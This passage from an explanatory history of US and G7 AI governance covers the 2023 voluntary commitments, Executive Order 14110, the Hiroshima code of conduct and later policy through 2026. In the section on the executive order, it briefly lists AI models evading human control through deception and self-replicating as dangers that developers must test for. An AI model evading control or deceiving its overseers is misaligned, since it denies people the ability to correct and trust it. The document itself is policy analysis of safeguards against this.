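The 16 companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the tables. The companies scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92 percent, but half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The other half averaged 84 percent, still the highest for any commitment.

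A low score means that the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have done the work without publishing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only the sixth commitment required publication. That is slightly too generous to the companies, which also promised in the first commitment to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. The 35 percent average for red-teaming is therefore harder to excuse than the average for weight security, where secrecy can be sensible. However, the researchers scored each company's flagship model, and some of those models may never have been powerful enough for the July commitments to cover.

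High scores also need careful interpretation. OpenAI got full marks for letting outsiders report flaws, months after Stein-Perlman had criticised its bug bounty for excluding the models. OpenAI may have improved the scheme in between, or the wording may be loose enough to support both judgements. Because the study has no figures from before July 2023, it can't show that the commitments changed anything. Bloomberg Government reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments partly formalised what the big companies were already doing.

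The promise to publish reports got its most public test in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the model was "almost certainly" within the scope of the White House commitments. They also noted that OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, another product, weeks late. Google published a short document on Gemini three weeks after the release and called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. British lawmakers were still complaining about the delay in August, as Fortune reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Google had a case under the literal wording, because the companies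 had promised a report on each new model but set no deadline. But publishing a report after the public has started using a model does little for Biden's idea that safety comes before release.

In the same month, Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) said the watchdog group the Midas Project discovered the removal, and reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour the commitments. President Donald Trump had by then revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but no one had formally cancelled the commitments.

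*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the design of such promises on six dimensions of governance, finding it "failing" on four and "strained" on two. This is partly because companies can revise their commitments unilaterally and do not have to justify their safety decisions in any forum. The rating covers the White House commitments, later pledges made in Seoul and the companies' own safety policies, so it applies to the voluntary approach in general more than to the July 2023 text.

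## Executive Order 14110 and the G7 code of conduct of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, more than three months after he had promised in July to take executive action on AI within weeks. The G7 leaders published their voluntary International Code of Conduct for AI developers the same day. Unlike the code and anything else Biden had announced since April, the order put a legal duty on some developers.

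### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defense.

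The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its maker has added safeguards against these uses. The third example is a version of the fear of AI "getting out of hand", which Biden had relayed from other people in June.

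Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order also set a numerical test. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations.

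Developers had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the model's results in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any" red-teaming they had conducted on four dangers, so a company that had done none had no results to report. The four dangers were biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

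Most of the order's 36 pages are instructions to federal agencies. They follow eight principles, on safety, innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. The Energy Department, for example, was to build tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Regulators were to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure every year. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models. Biden also ordered a hiring drive for AI specialists and set up a White House council to coordinate the agencies' work.

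### "Prove" they are safe

Biden opened the signing ceremony by speaking for several minutes about a new contract for car workers. He then spoke about AI more bluntly than he had before. "It must be governed," he said, according to the White House transcript, and he called the executive order the most significant action any government had ever taken on AI safety.

He then said that he was using the Defense Production Act to make companies "prove that their most powerful systems are safe before allowing them to be used". Section 4.2 required disclosure, but not proof of safety. It set no safety standard and did not require official approval, so a company could report alarming test results and release the model anyway. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) also described it as a requirement to disclose details of training and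 safety testing.

Biden's next sentence was closer to the order's text. He said this meant companies had to tell the government about the large systems they were developing and share "rigorous independent test results". But section 4.2 does not require the testers to be independent. The order comes closest to his main claim in its statement of principles, which calls for ways to test systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". That is an aim for federal policy and places no requirement on companies.

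Disclosure still had some value because companies had to report on planned training as well as finished models. Officials might have learned of a dangerous system well before its release and pressed the company to wait, though they would have had to rely on persuasion or some other law.

Biden's most vivid example was voice cloning. He said fraudsters needed only a three-second recording of your voice to make an imitation that could fool your family and even you. He had seen a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" His remedy was for the Commerce Department to help develop standards for watermarking and labelling AI content, so that when your loved ones heard your voice on the phone, "they'll know it's really you". This promised too much, because although labels help with content from companies that apply them, fraudsters will look for tools that don't add them.

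Biden again said that Congress needed to act, and thanked Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer for his work on AI legislation. He described only the privacy bill in any detail. This time he left out the requirement that companies put health and safety first in what they build.

He also credited the G7 with just producing the "first-ever international code of conduct" for developing AI safely. He did not mention Japan or Hiroshima, or that he was one of the leaders who had issued the code. The code builds on the OECD's AI principles of 2019, so "first-ever" is defensible only if a code of conduct is different from a set of principles.

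### From ten principles to eleven actions

The Hiroshima communiqué had given the G7 ministers a list of topics. Over the summer, the OECD compiled a report for them on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. On September 7, the ministers met online and promised to develop guiding principles and a code of conduct for the leaders to discuss. Their statement (G7, 2023) already contained ten draft principles for developers.

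In a three-paragraph statement on October 30 (G7, 2023), the leaders welcomed the finished principles and code, called on developers to commit to the code, and told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has eleven actions. Ten develop the September draft and cover testing, monitoring after release, public reporting, information sharing, risk management policies, security, labelling, safety research, work on global problems and technical standards. The eleventh is new and covers the quality of training data and the protection of personal data and copyright, which the ministers had said in September they were still considering. The code describes itself as voluntary guidance that governments will review and update, and each country may apply it in its own way.

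On four subjects, the code compares with the two American texts as follows:

| Subject | July commitments | Executive Order 14110 | G7 code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangers to test for | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication, bias | Until NIST issued guidelines: biological weapons, hacking, tools that influence events, self-replication | All the dangers on the July list, plus nuclear weapons, models that train other models, threats to democracy, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city |
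| Who sees the test results | The public, with dangerous capabilities only as far as is "responsible" | The federal government | The public, in reports that developers keep up to date |
| Model weights | Limit access and watch for insider threats | Tell the government who holds them and how they are protected | Limit access and watch for insider threats |
| Marking AI content | Sound and images | Government to help develop labelling | AI-generated content in general, where technically feasible |

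Of the order, the code and the July voluntary commitments, only the order has legal force. But the code's wording comes closest to what Biden said at the signing. Its introduction says that organizations "should not develop or deploy" advanced systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The companies that made the July commitments had not promised to withhold a dangerous model, and section 4.2 of the order did not require them to. But the code does not define a substantial risk and leaves that judgement to the developer.

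### How much of the code was American?

There is good evidence that the July commitments shaped the code. Each of the eight has a recognisable counterpart among the ten principles that the ministers drafted seven weeks later. Only the principles on risk management policies and technical standards had no matching July commitment.

The shared wording is better evidence of borrowing than the shared topics, since any list of AI risks from 2023 would probably have included hacking and bias. Both texts use the same words to say that hacking capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications and might be appropriate to include". Both call for a program against insider threats "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", and both propose "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report flaws. The code offers guidance,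 but it refers in one place to "organizations making these commitments", which suggests that somebody adapted it from a list of commitments.

Blinken and Raimondo wrote in July 2023 that they would use the Hiroshima process to "internationalise" the voluntary commitments. In its May 2024 cyberspace strategy, the State Department wrote that the United States had "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the G7 process, in a passage reproduced in *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust*. The department had an interest in taking credit, but one of the companies that made the commitments gave a similar account. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* described the code as building on existing commitments "like those made at the White House in July".

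This overlap does not make the code an American document. Its sections on copyright, personal data and democratic values have little or no basis in the July commitments, and copyright and disinformation had been on the G7's agenda since the spring. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, found that the code builds on existing policies across the G7's members. The White House had also consulted the other six governments before it announced the commitments, so some of the shared phrases may have originated with them, though only the negotiating drafts could settle this.

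The case for a link between the order and the code is much weaker. They share a date, the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and a concern with weapons and self-replication, but the phrase and both concerns were already in the July commitments. The date probably has more to do with Britain's AI safety summit, which opened two days later. The G7 leaders mentioned the summit in their statement, and Harris was leaving for it the day after the signing. In section 11 of the order, Biden did tell the State Department to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those of the American companies, but the G7 had already supported such commitments by the time he signed it.

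### Objections to the order

Republicans mainly attacked the use of the Defense Production Act. At a House hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, called its use inconsistent because Biden had not used the same law to speed up environmental permits for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Senator Mike Rounds told Politico that there was "not a national emergency" on AI. The administration answered that the threat to national security justified using the act, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024).

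The fullest version of the case came at a March 2024 hearing, recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, called the use of the act "quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general argued that the law lets the government promote production but not "gatekeep and regulate" a new technology. She added that AI was not going away, so the emergency powers had no natural end. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

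"Gatekeeping" describes section 4.2 poorly, because the section did not require companies to get approval before releasing a system. Thierer's phrase fits Biden's speech better than his order, and Biden made the critics' charge more believable by telling the public that companies would have to prove their systems safe. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later pointed out that Biden had used only the Defense Production Act's power to gather information, in Title VII, and not its core power to compel production, in Title I. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) also noted the irony that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, a member of a Republican administration, threatened in February 2026 to use the act, probably under Title I, to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms.

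Two narrower objections are stronger. One is that collecting safety reports indefinitely is far from what Congress intended in 1950, even if the text of Title VII allows it. The other came from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution. Mace quoted him as warning that a government file on the country's AI computing sites would be a "target list" for foreign hackers. Companies did have to report the location of large clusters, and Mace noted that federal agencies had a poor record of protecting such data.

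Critics accepted parts of the order. In written testimony for the same hearing, Chilson (2024), of the Abundance Institute, called section 4.2 a misuse of the Defense Production Act but thought Biden was justified in managing the government's own use of AI. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, quoted witnesses Republicans had invited to an earlier hearing, who had praised the order as an important step. He also argued that rules can help an industry grow by earning consumers' trust. He did not address the legal argument about the act in his opening statement.

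### Revocation and what replaced it

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (Counsel Stack, notes to the US Code). Biden's order had been in force for less than fifteen months. In another order that month, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a new action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

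For the rest of 2025 the administration put much of its effort into stopping the states from regulating AI. The Senate dropped a moratorium on state AI laws in July, and an attempt to put one into the annual defense bill failed in December, according to Michigan Public (2025). Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, in which he asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to a LawAI commentary. California and New York passed laws on the most advanced models anyway, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported.

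In 2026 Trump moved partway back towards Biden's position. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the government would design a framework for developers to give it access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Trump had pulled an earlier version over concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) called the order a drastic change in the administration's stance.

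Biden's order required companies to report to the government but did not ask for their models, while Trump's asked for models before release but let companies refuse. Neither order gave officials the power to block a release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) makes this point about Trump's order. The Trump administration finished its framework for testing models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

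Congress has not passed the kind of law that Biden and his critics both said was its job to pass. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One bipartisan draft would suspend some state laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Democrats won heavily in the November midterm elections. Londono expects the new Congress to want stricter rules but notes that Trump could veto them (2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026) advises companies to expect more congressional investigations and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

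### The Hiroshima AI Process since 2023

The G7 process outlasted Biden's order. On December 1, 2023, the ministers completed the policy framework that the leaders had asked for, adding principles for everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI. They also promised to propose ways to monitor whether developers followed the code (G7, 2023).

The OECD took on the monitoring at the G7's request. It tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched it on February 7, 2025. Companies describe their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers, which readers can compare, but does not audit them. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* (2025) notes that a listing is not an endorsement or a certificate.

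The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that reported, along with Japanese firms such as NTT and Fujitsu.

On May 28, 2026, the OECD launched a simpler second version of the framework in Paris, meant to attract smaller companies and to cover AI agents. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others are small French firms that do not build frontier models, so the longer list is better evidence of the framework's reach than of oversight of the most powerful systems. Anthropic was not on the list at the launch, though organisations can report at any time.

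The US government's current position on the process is hard to establish. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended its instruction to the State Department to promote voluntary commitments abroad. His own orders of 2025 and 2026 deal mainly with American competitiveness, state laws and cybersecurity. Even so, several of the largest American developers have continued to take part.
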